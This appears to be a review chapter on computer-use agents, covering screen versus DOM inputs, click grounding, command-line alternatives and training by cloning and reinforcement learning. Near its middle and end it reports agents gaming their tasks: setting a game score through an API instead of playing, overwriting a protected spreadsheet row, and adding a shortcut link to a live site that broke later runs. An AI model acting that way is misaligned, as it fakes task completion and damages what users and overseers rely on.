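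Some products combine sources because each can fill gaps in another. GitHub (2026) announced in October that its Copilot assistant could operate desktop programs by reading both their accessible content and what is on the screen. On a Mac, the user has to grant Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. Anthropic separates the two approaches, with a desktop tool that works from screenshots and a browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. Combining sources gives the model more to process at every step, and the sources can conflict, for example when the DOM lists a button that a pop-up is covering.

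### Removing one input at a time

When Humphreys and colleagues removed the DOM from their agent's inputs, performance fell by 75%. Removing the screen image reduced performance less, even on tasks where the agent had to work with drawn shapes and lines.

The exercises favoured the DOM because, on those miniature pages, it represented even the drawings cleanly, shape by shape, so the pixels added little. Humphreys and colleagues warned that this would not hold for computer use in general, and that their agent needed to get better at working from pixels alone.

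The picture was also hard to read. It was 220 by 165 pixels, and the network condensed it into 154 patches, each covering roughly 16 by 16 pixels, or a few small letters. The agent did not start from a pretrained model, so it had to learn what its words meant from the exercises. Without the DOM, it would also have had to learn to read from those patches, which probably explains much of the drop. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

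The researchers also tested a version of the agent that acted by naming a DOM element to click or fill in. It did worse than the standard agent with its mouse and keyboard, partly because it could not drag or click inside a drawing. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human demonstrations consisted of mouse movements, many of which had no equivalent among the new actions. In a cleaner comparison, an agent given both kinds of action did no better than one with mouse and keyboard alone.

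The standard agent entered text by picking from a list of strings that came with the exercise, rather than composing it. Another version, without the list, learned to highlight the words in the instruction and drag them into the form.

By 2026, screenshots had overtaken the DOM as the main input. All seven model families in the main *OSWorld 2.0* experiments worked from screenshots. Pretrained models can read text in images, so the DOM is no longer the only practical source of text.

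### From grid cells to written coordinates

DeepMind's agent chose where to move the pointer from a grid of 51 columns and 51 rows. The size of a cell depends on the size of the screen:

| Screen | Cell width | Cell height |
|---|---|---|
| 220 × 165 | 220 / 51 ≈ 4.3 pixels | 165 / 51 ≈ 3.2 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | 1920 / 51 ≈ 37.6 pixels | 1080 / 51 ≈ 21.2 pixels |

On the small screen this was precise enough for any button. On an ordinary monitor it would not have been. Suppose the agent always clicks the centre of the chosen cell, and a 16-pixel icon lies at a random place on the screen. The chance that the icon contains the centre of any cell is

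$$\frac{16}{37.6} \times \frac{16}{21.2} \approx 0.32$$

So about two thirds of such icons would be impossible to hit, however well the agent understood the screen.

A finer grid would solve this. Cells of 16 pixels or less need 120 columns and 68 rows. DeepMind's network chose the column first and then the row, so it would have to score 188 options instead of 102. But a grid still requires a special output component, which a pretrained language model lacks.

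Numbering the elements on the screen means the model doesn't have to give exact coordinates. The scaffold gives the model a numbered list, the model outputs "17", and the scaffold looks up the location of element 17. Adept's ACT-1 worked in a similar way. The method fails if the list omits the target or if the target is a point inside a picture, such as a street corner on a map.

Most current agents write the coordinates as text. The model already produces text, so this method needs no new parts, and it can specify any pixel in the image. The developer Simon Willison noted this ability when Anthropic released its first computer tool in October 2024. He thought the company might have caught up with Google's Gemini, which could already return boxes around objects.

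An agent can also express its actions as code. Sometimes this changes only the format, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, where most models other than Claude output short Python commands that move the mouse or press keys. In OpenAI's sample program for GPT-6 Astra, the model instead writes JavaScript that controls a browser through Playwright, a library for automating web pages, so one script can read a table, fill in five fields and press a button. OpenAI still instructs the model to inspect a screenshot before acting and to check the screen after each short group of actions.

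### Training a model to hit the target

Written coordinates are useful only if the model gets them right. The model first learns this skill, called grounding, from examples that pair a screenshot and an instruction with the position of the target. This training usually rewards matching the exact digits in the example, even though a click anywhere on the button would work. A model that writes a point one pixel away may therefore get little more credit than one that writes a point across the screen.

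Reinforcement learning fits the purpose better. The simplest reward is 1 if the predicted point falls inside the target's box $B$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\hat{x}, \hat{y}) \in B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many recent systems train in two stages, and the second can use relatively few examples. *GroundGUI* (2026) follows supervised training with a stage that combines reinforcement learning and distillation (learning from another model's outputs), using 12,000 examples. *GUI-C$^2$* (2026) beat an earlier system trained on 17,000 examples while using only 4,624.

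Other researchers change the training task or the model's output. *BiGrounder* (2026) trains a model in both directions, from an instruction to a place on the screen and from a place back to an instruction. *Seg2Click* (2026) has the model mark all the pixels where a click would work instead of naming a single point. On a difficult test, this method reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for an earlier method, GUI-Actor, using the same small base model. *BiGrounder* produced a smaller gain on the same test, raising an already strong base model from 65.2% to 65.7%.

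### Grounding on dense professional screens

That test, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and Lin, 2025), uses full-resolution screenshots of programs such as SolidWorks, MATLAB, Stata and Excel. According to *FocusUI* (2026), it has 1,581 examples from 23 professional applications, and the average screenshot measures 3267 by 1727 pixels. The model receives a screenshot and a short instruction, and its answer counts as correct if the point it picks falls inside the target's box. *GUI-Libra* (2026) contrasts the test with ScreenSpot-V2, an easier set of everyday screens from phones, websites and desktops.

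Scores have risen quickly. The first three figures below come from *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), and the others from *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Released | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.8% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 2025 | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 72.7% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | July 2026 | 76.6% (81.5% with zoom) |
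| UI-Venus-2 (27B) | September 2026 | 79.1% |

GPT-4o could describe a screenshot well but was very poor at pointing to things in it. The 9-billion-parameter version of UI-Venus-2 scored 78.5%, nearly the same as the version three times its size, so accurate pointing does not require a very large model.

Icons remain much harder for agents to locate than text. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) trained a model on computer-use sessions whose screens came from an image generator, and the model found 72.0% of text targets but only 32.9% of icons. A text label can be read, but an icon in a CAD program may mean nothing to someone who hasn't used the program. Small size adds to the difficulty. When *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) had a model look more closely at promising regions before answering, the model's accuracy on CAD icons rose from 14.1% to only 40.6%, so magnification solves only part of the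 problem.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, show how such a closer look can work without any further training:

1. The model predicts the target's position on the full screenshot nine times, once with its most likely answer and eight times with some randomness.
2. The program groups nearby predictions and keeps up to four regions.
3. It enlarges each region, and the model locates the target again.
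4. The program draws a red ring around each new answer and asks the same model whether the ringed element fits the instruction.
5. It repeats the search inside the best region, with six more predictions and up to three smaller regions, and clicks the highest-scoring point of all.

The score in the fourth step compares how strongly the model favours each reply:

$$m = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

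The zooming method raised one general model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 23.6% to 53.6%, but it can require up to 29 model outputs for a single click. On a different test, one model already trained for grounding lost three points with the method. Anthropic also recommends zooming for crowded screens, but it found no consistent benefit from cutting screenshots into fixed tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over them. Zooming into a chosen region probably works better because the model has already used the whole screen to choose that region.

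Comparing scores across papers is risky. *AutoGUIWorld* reports that training raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 31.7% to 57.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but *BiGrounder* reports 64.5% for the same model without extra training. Differences in set-up, perhaps in image size or prompting, apparently changed the score more than the training did.

An average score can also hide weaknesses. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) places the same artificial icon at different points of a 40-by-40 grid on ten real screenshots. Each model had its own blind zones, where it repeatedly missed the icon whatever the background. *GlassGround* (2026), which tests grounding through wearable cameras, lists other new tests with overlapping windows, altered layouts and reworded instructions. VenusBench-GD includes instructions that nothing on the screen can satisfy, so a model has to decline to click. UI-Venus-2 scored 80.1% on the benchmark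 as a whole.

Small differences in click accuracy add up over a task. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 97.5% on the ordinary screens in ScreenSpot-V2 and 76.6% on the professional screens in ScreenSpot-Pro. If a task needed ten correct clicks in a row, and misses were independent, the agent would succeed about 78% of the time on the ordinary screens and 7% on the professional ones. Real agents do better because they can notice a miss and try again, but each retry takes time.

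### Commands instead of clicks

An agent can avoid grounding if the program accepts commands. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules. Displaying hydrogen bonds takes 10 actions through the menus and dialogs, 3 if the agent clicks into the command field, types a command and presses Enter, and 1 if it can submit the command directly.

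To test the value of commands, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on 20,000 recorded steps. The copy trained on a mixture of clicks and commands completed 55.0% of tasks in scientific software, while the copy trained on recordings without commands completed 26.6%. The test allowed commands in every program except Celestia, an astronomy program, so the second copy had an option it had not been trained to use. The result shows that training with commands helps when commands are available.

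Commands also give clearer feedback than clicks. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that a command returns an exit code, a number indicating success or failure, while the agent has to work out the result of a click from a picture. It also warns that commands are harder to undo. A file manager normally moves a deleted folder to the bin, but the usual UNIX delete command does not.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far between agents that use a graphical user interface (GUI) and agents that use a command-line interface (CLI). Its 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs had the same goal, starting point and final check for both kinds of agent. The GUI agents could use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The CLI agents could use only ready-made commands from CLI-Anything, an open project that provides commands for operating desktop programs.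 They could not write free-form code or edit the files directly.

| Model | Method | Tasks passed in full | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Screen | 59.1% | 456 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Screen | 55.9% | 346 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Commands | 48.2% | 188 s |
| GPT-5.4 | Commands | 24.3% | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 24.3% | 249 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands | 69.3% | 163 s |

With the original commands, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 each passed more than twice as many tasks by clicking on the screen as by using commands, mostly because the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. In Audacity, an audio editor, every screen agent could add four chapter labels to a recording, but every command agent failed because its commands did not reliably create them. The command agents did better on a four-page diagram in draw.io because they could create the pages and shapes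 directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

Zhou and colleagues then repaired the commands, and GPT-5.5 overtook the best screen agent with a score of 69.3%. They had used the final checks to find what was missing, so that score is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect on new tasks. Even with the repairs, commands did worse than the screen on spreadsheets (41.7% against 61.1%) and web tasks (35.3% against 88.2%).

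The screen agents had trouble mainly with long sequences. In a sample of 80 failures, they carried out a procedure wrongly in 61% and failed to find the right control in 39%. When Zhou and colleagues added the exact menu paths and confirmations to the instructions for 176 tasks, the agent worked 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

Two other comparisons gave the command-line agent more freedom or more suitable work. *OpenComputer* (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use general Bash and Python as well as the ready-made commands. It still passed fewer tasks than the screen agents, which reached 75.2% with GPT-5.4 and 73.0% with the same Sonnet model, but it took 141 seconds per task, against 622 for the Sonnet screen agent. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks chosen to suit commands, such as bulk changes and filtering by several conditions.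 Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, in about half as many steps. On tasks that spanned several apps, no screen agent scored above 11%.

Differences in the operations available to each agent can explain why these results seem to conflict. Commands give better results unless they lack an operation the task needs, in which case they give worse ones. The earlier comparison by Aggarwal and Welleck fits this explanation, because it gave both routes identical functions and the scores barely differed.

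### Several actions per turn

Part of the speed of code comes from doing many things without stopping to look. A screen agent can gain some of that speed by batching its clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld 2.0* tested this with two Claude models:

| Model | Actions per turn | Tasks completed | Partial score | Turns per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
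| Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |
| Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |

With batched actions, Opus 4.7 took half as many turns and completed more tasks, at a slightly lower cost. The improvement amounts to about five of the 108 tasks, and the partial score did not rise, so chance may account for some of it. Batching also let the agent take more actions. It averaged 597, so the 500-step limit must have counted turns, which would cap an agent taking one action per turn at 500 actions. Newer models have since done better with batching. Steel.dev's public leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.4% completion.

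### Agents that avoid the screen

Agents that can use either code or the graphical interface vary widely in how much they use each. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget for code, APIs or direct work on files. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% for these and about 37% for the graphical interface. These figures can't establish which approach is better, because they come from one run per model and the models differ in many other ways.

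They do help explain how each model fails. In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new messages kept changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the XML inside the workbook file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one person's approval in another program. Overall, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus. MiniMax M3 switched between code and clicking more than the others, and it scored zero on 45%.

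Such runs support letting agents act through code. GPT-5.5 reached about the same partial score as the batching version of Opus 4.7 with a quarter of the actions. Few users will mind if an agent buys a train ticket with a script instead of by clicking buttons.

*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), by the start-up Steelman Labs, takes the opposite view. It argues that agents avoid the interface because they are bad at using it, and that finding a website's hidden API is a far more complicated way to book a room than clicking. In its best example, the hotel task with the drifting pop-up, GPT-5.5 booked the room by reading the site's JavaScript, finding the internal address that accepts reservations and sending one there directly. In another task, Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score through the API instead of playing. These methods don't work in programs that can only be operated through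 their windows, and they may skip a warning or rule that appears only on the visible page.

Steelman Labs is developing a separate model for fast mouse control, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. The evidence for it is mixed. The drifting pop-up is a real limit of agents that work from occasional screenshots, but Zhou and colleagues found that agents confined to the screen could complete more than half of their tasks. An agent may also choose code simply because it is quicker. Whatever the reason, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs in *OSWorld 2.0*.

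Developers have mostly settled on giving agents both screen control and commands. According to instructions that Willison reprinted in 2024, Claude had no terminal in its first computer tool and had to start programs by clicking their icons. Anthropic's current example supplies a terminal and a text editor alongside the mouse. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has trained its models to switch between visual control and scripts. *ClawGUI* (2026), a system for operating phones and other devices, uses commands wherever a program accepts them and the screen elsewhere. GitHub says it added screen control to Copilot, which already worked from the command line, because some older programs have only a graphical interface, with no API or commands.

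## Training from demonstrations and reward

Before pretrained models could read a screen, researchers tried to train computer-control agents by recording people doing tasks with a mouse and keyboard, training an agent to imitate them, and then letting it improve by trial and error. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues tried this in *World of Bits* (2017), with disappointing results. In 2022, Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind tried it again with almost 400 times as much data, and their agent, CC-Net, matched people's average score on an extended set of the *World of Bits* tasks.

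### MiniWoB and the first attempt

MiniWoB is a set of 100 web tasks that OpenAI built for Universe, 80 of which it released. Each task runs on a page of 160 by 210 pixels. A short program generates a new version of the task for every attempt, with different names in an inbox or different dates for a flight, and then checks the result. Most tasks give a single reward at the end, +1 for success and −1 for failure. An agent can therefore practise millions of times without anyone judging its attempts.

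Shi and colleagues collected 17 hours of demonstrations, about ten minutes per task. Their network worked mainly from pixels. At each step it picked a cell in a 20-by-20 grid and one of three actions, giving 1,200 possible choices.

Scores are percentages of the human success rate. An agent acting at random scored 20.8%, because many of the tasks need only a click or two. Cloning raised the score to 24.8%, and reinforcement learning after cloning raised it to 34.8%. On compound tasks, which combine several kinds of interaction, the score was 4.3%.

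### Compounding errors and sparse reward

One weakness of cloning, which matters more as tasks get longer, is that the model learns only from situations that a competent person got into. When it runs on its own, its situations depend on its earlier actions. If it opens the wrong email, which no demonstrator did, the training data has no example of what to do next, and another mistake becomes more likely.

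Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a wrong action in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and $T$ the number of steps. Let $J$ be the expected cost of a whole attempt, where each step costs at most 1. For the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ and the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$,

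$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square has a simple explanation. A mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, the expected damage is at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

An error rate of one in a thousand can spoil an average of 0.055 steps in a 10-step task and 5.05 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long can suffer roughly 90 times the damage.

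Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. In each round, the current agent runs, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the agent trains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss is then about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can undo a wrong click in a step or two, $u$ is small. If the agent has already pressed "Submit", $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, and the extra loss again grows with $T^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this $T^2$ growth in the worst case, even when the learner can query the expert. DAgger also requires someone to correct the agent as it trains, which takes much more effort than recording people at work.

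Reinforcement learning doesn't have this mismatch, since the agent practises in the situations that its own actions produce. Its difficulty is getting started. Suppose the right target covers 10 cells of the World of Bits grid and only one of the three actions works. A random choice is then correct with probability 10/1,200, or 1 in 120. Four correct choices in a row have a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{120}\right)^4 \approx \frac{1}{207{,}000{,}000}$$

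Until the agent first succeeds, every attempt earns the same −1, so it cannot tell promising actions from useless ones, a problem known as sparse reward. For example, booking a flight on a copy of the Alaska Airlines booking page takes at least 11 actions, and the page has over 200 elements. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) estimated that a random agent's chance of earning any positive reward on this task is below $10^{-20}$.

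The argument for combining behavioral cloning with reinforcement learning is that cloning produces an agent that succeeds occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent to recover from mistakes that no demonstrator made. With ten minutes of demonstrations per task, however, cloning produced an agent barely better than chance, so there was little to reinforce.

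### Demonstrations as a guide to the search

Liu and colleagues trained an agent with fewer demonstrations by using them to limit what the agent tries, rather than having it copy the demonstrated actions.

From one recording of someone forwarding an email, the program finds every description of each action that its small built-in language can express. If the person clicked on a message from Bob, the descriptions include "click an element near the text Bob", which is too specific to this inbox, and "click any block on the page", which is too general. A workflow is a sequence of these descriptions, one per step, such as clicking an email title, clicking "Forward", typing into a text box and clicking "Send".

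Training then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a demonstration with a similar goal and draws one description $z_t$ for each step, according to weights it is learning.
2. It chooses at random among the actions that fit. If $z_t(s_t)$ is the set of fitting actions on the current page, each has probability $1/|z_t(s_t)|$.
3. If the attempt earns a reward, the descriptions it used become more likely, and the program saves the attempt.
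4. A separate neural network trains on the saved successes and then practises by itself.

The weights depend only on the demonstration and the step number, not on the page, so the program has few numbers to learn and learns quickly. Ignoring the page also makes the workflows poor agents on their own, but they only have to succeed occasionally. On one set of email tasks, the workflows succeeded 3% of the time, and the network trained on their successes reached 99%.

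Liu and colleagues also released MiniWoB++, which adds harder tasks to the original set, including longer ones, instructions that use synonyms, and forms whose layout changes. They gave the same network the same ten demonstrations per task and trained it in both ways. These are some of the results, as percentages of attempts that succeeded:

| Task | Most steps needed | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Workflow-guided |
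|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 named boxes | 7 | 98 | 100 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0 | 84 |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Handle a message in an inbox | 4 | 43 | 99 |
| Act on every matching social-media post | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Workflow guidance beat cloning by an average of 42 percentage points across the eleven tasks in this comparison. The cloned agents often pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration contains that click while the choice of boxes varies. They also often got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. More demonstrations helped them, but on several of the hardest tasks, cloning with 1,000 demonstrations still did worse than workflows with ten.

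The method also worked on a realistic page. In the original version of the Alaska Airlines task, the agent earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration. Shi and colleagues had reached 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations.

But the method that saved data was also less general. Liu and colleagues kept only the 40 MiniWoB tasks that an agent can do by clicking page elements and typing words from the goal. Someone also had to design the language of descriptions, which referred to parts of a web page, so a desktop program would need a different one. Other groups at the time likewise gave their agents special actions or a planned sequence of easier tasks. By 2022, a reader of this literature could reasonably have concluded that plain cloning and reinforcement learning could not teach agents to operate computers.

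### How DeepMind trained CC-Net

Humphreys and colleagues suspected that the plain recipe had simply been short of data. They kept the ordinary mouse and keyboard, and they designed the network with little that was specific to web pages. At each step, it processes its inputs in this order:

1. A stack of convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, turns the small screenshot into 154 vectors of 512 numbers each.
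2. A one-layer transformer turns each piece of text into one vector of the same length. The pieces are the instruction and the description of each element in the DOM. The network has entries for 370 words, and all other words share 1,000 more.
3. An eight-layer transformer combines the picture and the text, so that, for example, the word "Submit" in the instruction can affect how the network treats a button with that label.
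4. A two-layer LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, takes a summary of the result together with the previous action.
5. The network chooses one of ten types of action, including doing nothing. Where the action needs it, the network also chooses a cursor position, a key or one of the text strings supplied with the task.

The 77 paid participants recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks in about 6,300 hours, an average of around 23,000 demonstrations per task at nine or ten seconds each. Some participants first had to learn skills such as typing commands in a UNIX terminal. The researchers threw out the roughly 5% of demonstrations with a final reward below 0.5. They also cut up to ten steps in a row in which a person did nothing, which improved the results. They set aside 310,000 demonstrations to test how well the network predicted human actions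 it had not trained on.

They did not clone first and reinforce afterwards. The network started from random weights and trained on both signals at once, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual cloning loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the person's actions. The reinforcement loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the V-MPO algorithm, which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. The two losses have equal weight. Humphreys and colleagues saw early signs that cloning first might be more efficient, but chose the simpler procedure of using both losses together.

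### Results on 104 tasks

CC-Net's mean score matched that of the human participants. Neither training signal came close to that alone. The scores on individual tasks show where cloning broke down, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Task | People | Cloning only | Cloning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the only button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
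| Pick a date from a calendar | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Log in with a name and password | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Click moving items | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Find and delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent trained by behavioural cloning did well on tasks that need a single click. It did badly on almost every task that needs several correct actions in sequence, even with more than two million demonstrations. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. The demonstrations became useful for long tasks only when the agent could also practise.

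Although the agent's average score equaled that of the human participants, it scored zero on two tasks that most people could do, the memory game and the terminal task. In the memory game, it received a new screenshot only about twice a second and often missed one of the button presses it was supposed to repeat. The researchers could not explain why it failed the terminal task, since it managed other tasks that require typing. The agent's large lead on moving items is weak evidence of greater skill, because the participants' mouse movements probably arrived late over the network.

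Although the collection of demonstrations is large, the agent can't have memorised every answer from it. The flight task alone has over 1.9 billion possible versions, many times the number of demonstrations for all the tasks combined.

### Whether data was the missing factor

Humphreys and colleagues trained the same network on smaller and smaller shares of the demonstrations. With a thousandth of the data, about 6 hours, it quickly overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those recordings without getting better at predicting new ones. It scored no higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance improved steadily as the data increased to the full 6,300 hours, and had not levelled off by then.

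The new network was much stronger than the one in *World of Bits*, yet demonstrations on roughly the 2017 scale barely helped it. This is good evidence that a better network alone would not have been enough in 2017. The experiment doesn't show whether 6,300 hours of demonstrations would have been enough for the 2017 network, since nobody trained that network on the new data.

The results at the low end of the curve may also be worse than they had to be. To slow overfitting, the researchers scaled the weight of the cloning loss with the square root of the amount of data, so with a thousandth of the data the weight was about 3% of its usual value. They acknowledge that another algorithm might have learned more from a small dataset, and Liu and colleagues had already shown one that did. They argue that collecting data is a one-time cost, while the experiments needed to reduce the amount of data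 can easily cost more.

The gap between cloning alone and the full method is so large that the single run per condition and the hand-tuned settings cast little doubt on it. Results for individual tasks are less certain, because their scores varied a lot between runs with different amounts of data.

### Learning from one task for another

CC-Net performed better when trained on all 104 tasks together, which suggests that skills such as reading a label and moving the cursor to it carried over between tasks. But all of those tasks were in the training set, so the result doesn't show whether the skills also carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

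Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, tested this with an agent called Pix2Act, which worked from screenshots alone. They reused DeepMind's demonstrations for the 59 tasks that their own browser set-up could handle. Their network had already learned from a large number of web pages to predict simplified HTML code from a screenshot with parts hidden. They then trained it by cloning on 50 tasks and tested it on the other nine:

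| Starting network | Score on the nine tasks when training included them | Score when training left them out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on screenshots | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| Random weights | 11.0 | 7.6 |

Shaw and colleagues picked nine tasks that the agent had not practised but that they thought it could reasonably work out from the others. The pretrained agent kept less than half of its score on these tasks. Without pretraining, the agent had hardly any skill to transfer.

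Karpathy, one of the researchers behind *World of Bits*, gave a different explanation of the early failure in a 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the project "way too early" and said that the reward was too sparse for an agent that was mashing keys and clicking around. He thought the network lacked the representations, or general knowledge of text and images, that a model gets from pretraining.

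Pix2Act's results support Karpathy's explanation. With cloning alone, pretraining raised its score on the 59 tasks from 17.1 to 66.5 out of 100. CC-Net, also trained by cloning alone but able to read the DOM, scored 38.7 on the same tasks. But CC-Net also reached human-level scores without pretraining, so Karpathy's explanation is incomplete. On a fixed set of small exercises, a huge number of demonstrations combined with practice can make up for a lack of general knowledge. It is much harder to see how they could do so on the unfamiliar tasks that Universe was meant for.

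Pix2Act also needed reward. To improve on cloning, Shaw and colleagues used tree search, which tries several promising actions from a page, follows each for a few more steps and estimates which will end well. They added the successful attempts to the training data. Two rounds of this raised the agent's score from 66.5 to 96.2, above that of the human participants. The search requires repeatedly resetting the page to an earlier state, which is easy in MiniWoB++ but often impossible with a real account, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

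### Real products and free language

These results showed that ordinary behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning can teach an agent using a mouse and keyboard to carry out short instructions in a browser, if it has enough demonstrations. They left open whether the same method would work on real software with freely written instructions, because MiniWoB++ has scripted instructions and exact scores, and CC-Net normally received the strings it had to type.

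Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, moved some way towards real conditions. They built a shopping site with 1.18 million products from Amazon and had people write 12,087 requests, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Their agent worked at a higher level than CC-Net, by typing search queries and choosing from the links and buttons on each page. Its reward gave partial credit:

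$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price matched}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. Buying sneakers that meet every requirement except the colour therefore earns 3/4.

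| Shopper | Average score (of 100) | Requests met in full |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: search for the request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Cloning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Expert people | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score but not the share of requests met in full. The agent learned to buy sooner, visiting an average of 4.8 pages per attempt instead of 9.4, and it matched the requested options less often. Partial credit solved the problem of sparse reward, but it also rewarded nearly right purchases. Reinforcement learning had been decisive on MiniWoB++, where close attempts mostly earned nothing.

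WebShop also gave an early sign of how much a language model could contribute. The cloned agent started from BERT, which was pretrained on ordinary text. When Yao and colleagues gave random starting weights to the part that chooses links and buttons, the agent's success rate fell by nearly two thirds. They had only about 1,000 demonstrations, far too few to teach a network both English and how to shop.

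The combination of cloning and practice has outlasted the networks it was first tested on. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with a larger Llama model giving the demonstrations in place of people. They tested the result on tasks that the small model had not trained on, both in MiniWoB++ and in WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in real business software:

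| Training of the small model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 28.8% |
| Larger model that gave the demonstrations | 61.9% | 44.0% |

On MiniWoB++, combining cloning with reinforcement learning worked best, and it matched the peak performance of cloning alone with 55% of the computation. On WorkArena, reinforcement learning added only 2.4 points to cloning, little more than the margin of error, and the trained agents never solved 14 of the 33 tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute those failures partly to sparse reward and partly to the larger model, which could not provide demonstrations of tasks it was unable to complete. Some agents also earned the reward without doing the task as intended. One agent, asked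 to order hardware through a catalogue, added a direct link to the order form to its home page. The change stayed in place and caused later agents to fail.

MiniWoB++ is now nearly too easy to be a useful test. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), which studies how agents can learn from their mistakes, selected four kinds of task because its untrained agent already did so well on many of the others. On real websites, however, demonstrations are still a bottleneck. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes good ones as expensive to collect and notes that a fixed set covers little of a web that keeps changing. Its agent practises directly on live sites.

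## Building on pretrained models

CC-Net started from random weights, so it had to learn everything from demonstrations, including what "forward this email" means and where to click. A large pretrained model has already learned from manuals, help pages, program code and, more recently, screenshots, so it can work out that forwarding an email starts with opening it. Developers have used this knowledge in four ways: prompting the model, building a scaffold around it, training it on recorded trajectories, and letting it practise and rewarding its successes. Most current agents combine several of these.

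### Asking the model to criticise its plan

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, left the model's weights alone. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the prompt contained the instruction, the HTML code of the page and two or three demonstrations of the task. Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a step-by-step plan.
2. The scaffold asks the model to find problems with the plan, and then to write a better one.
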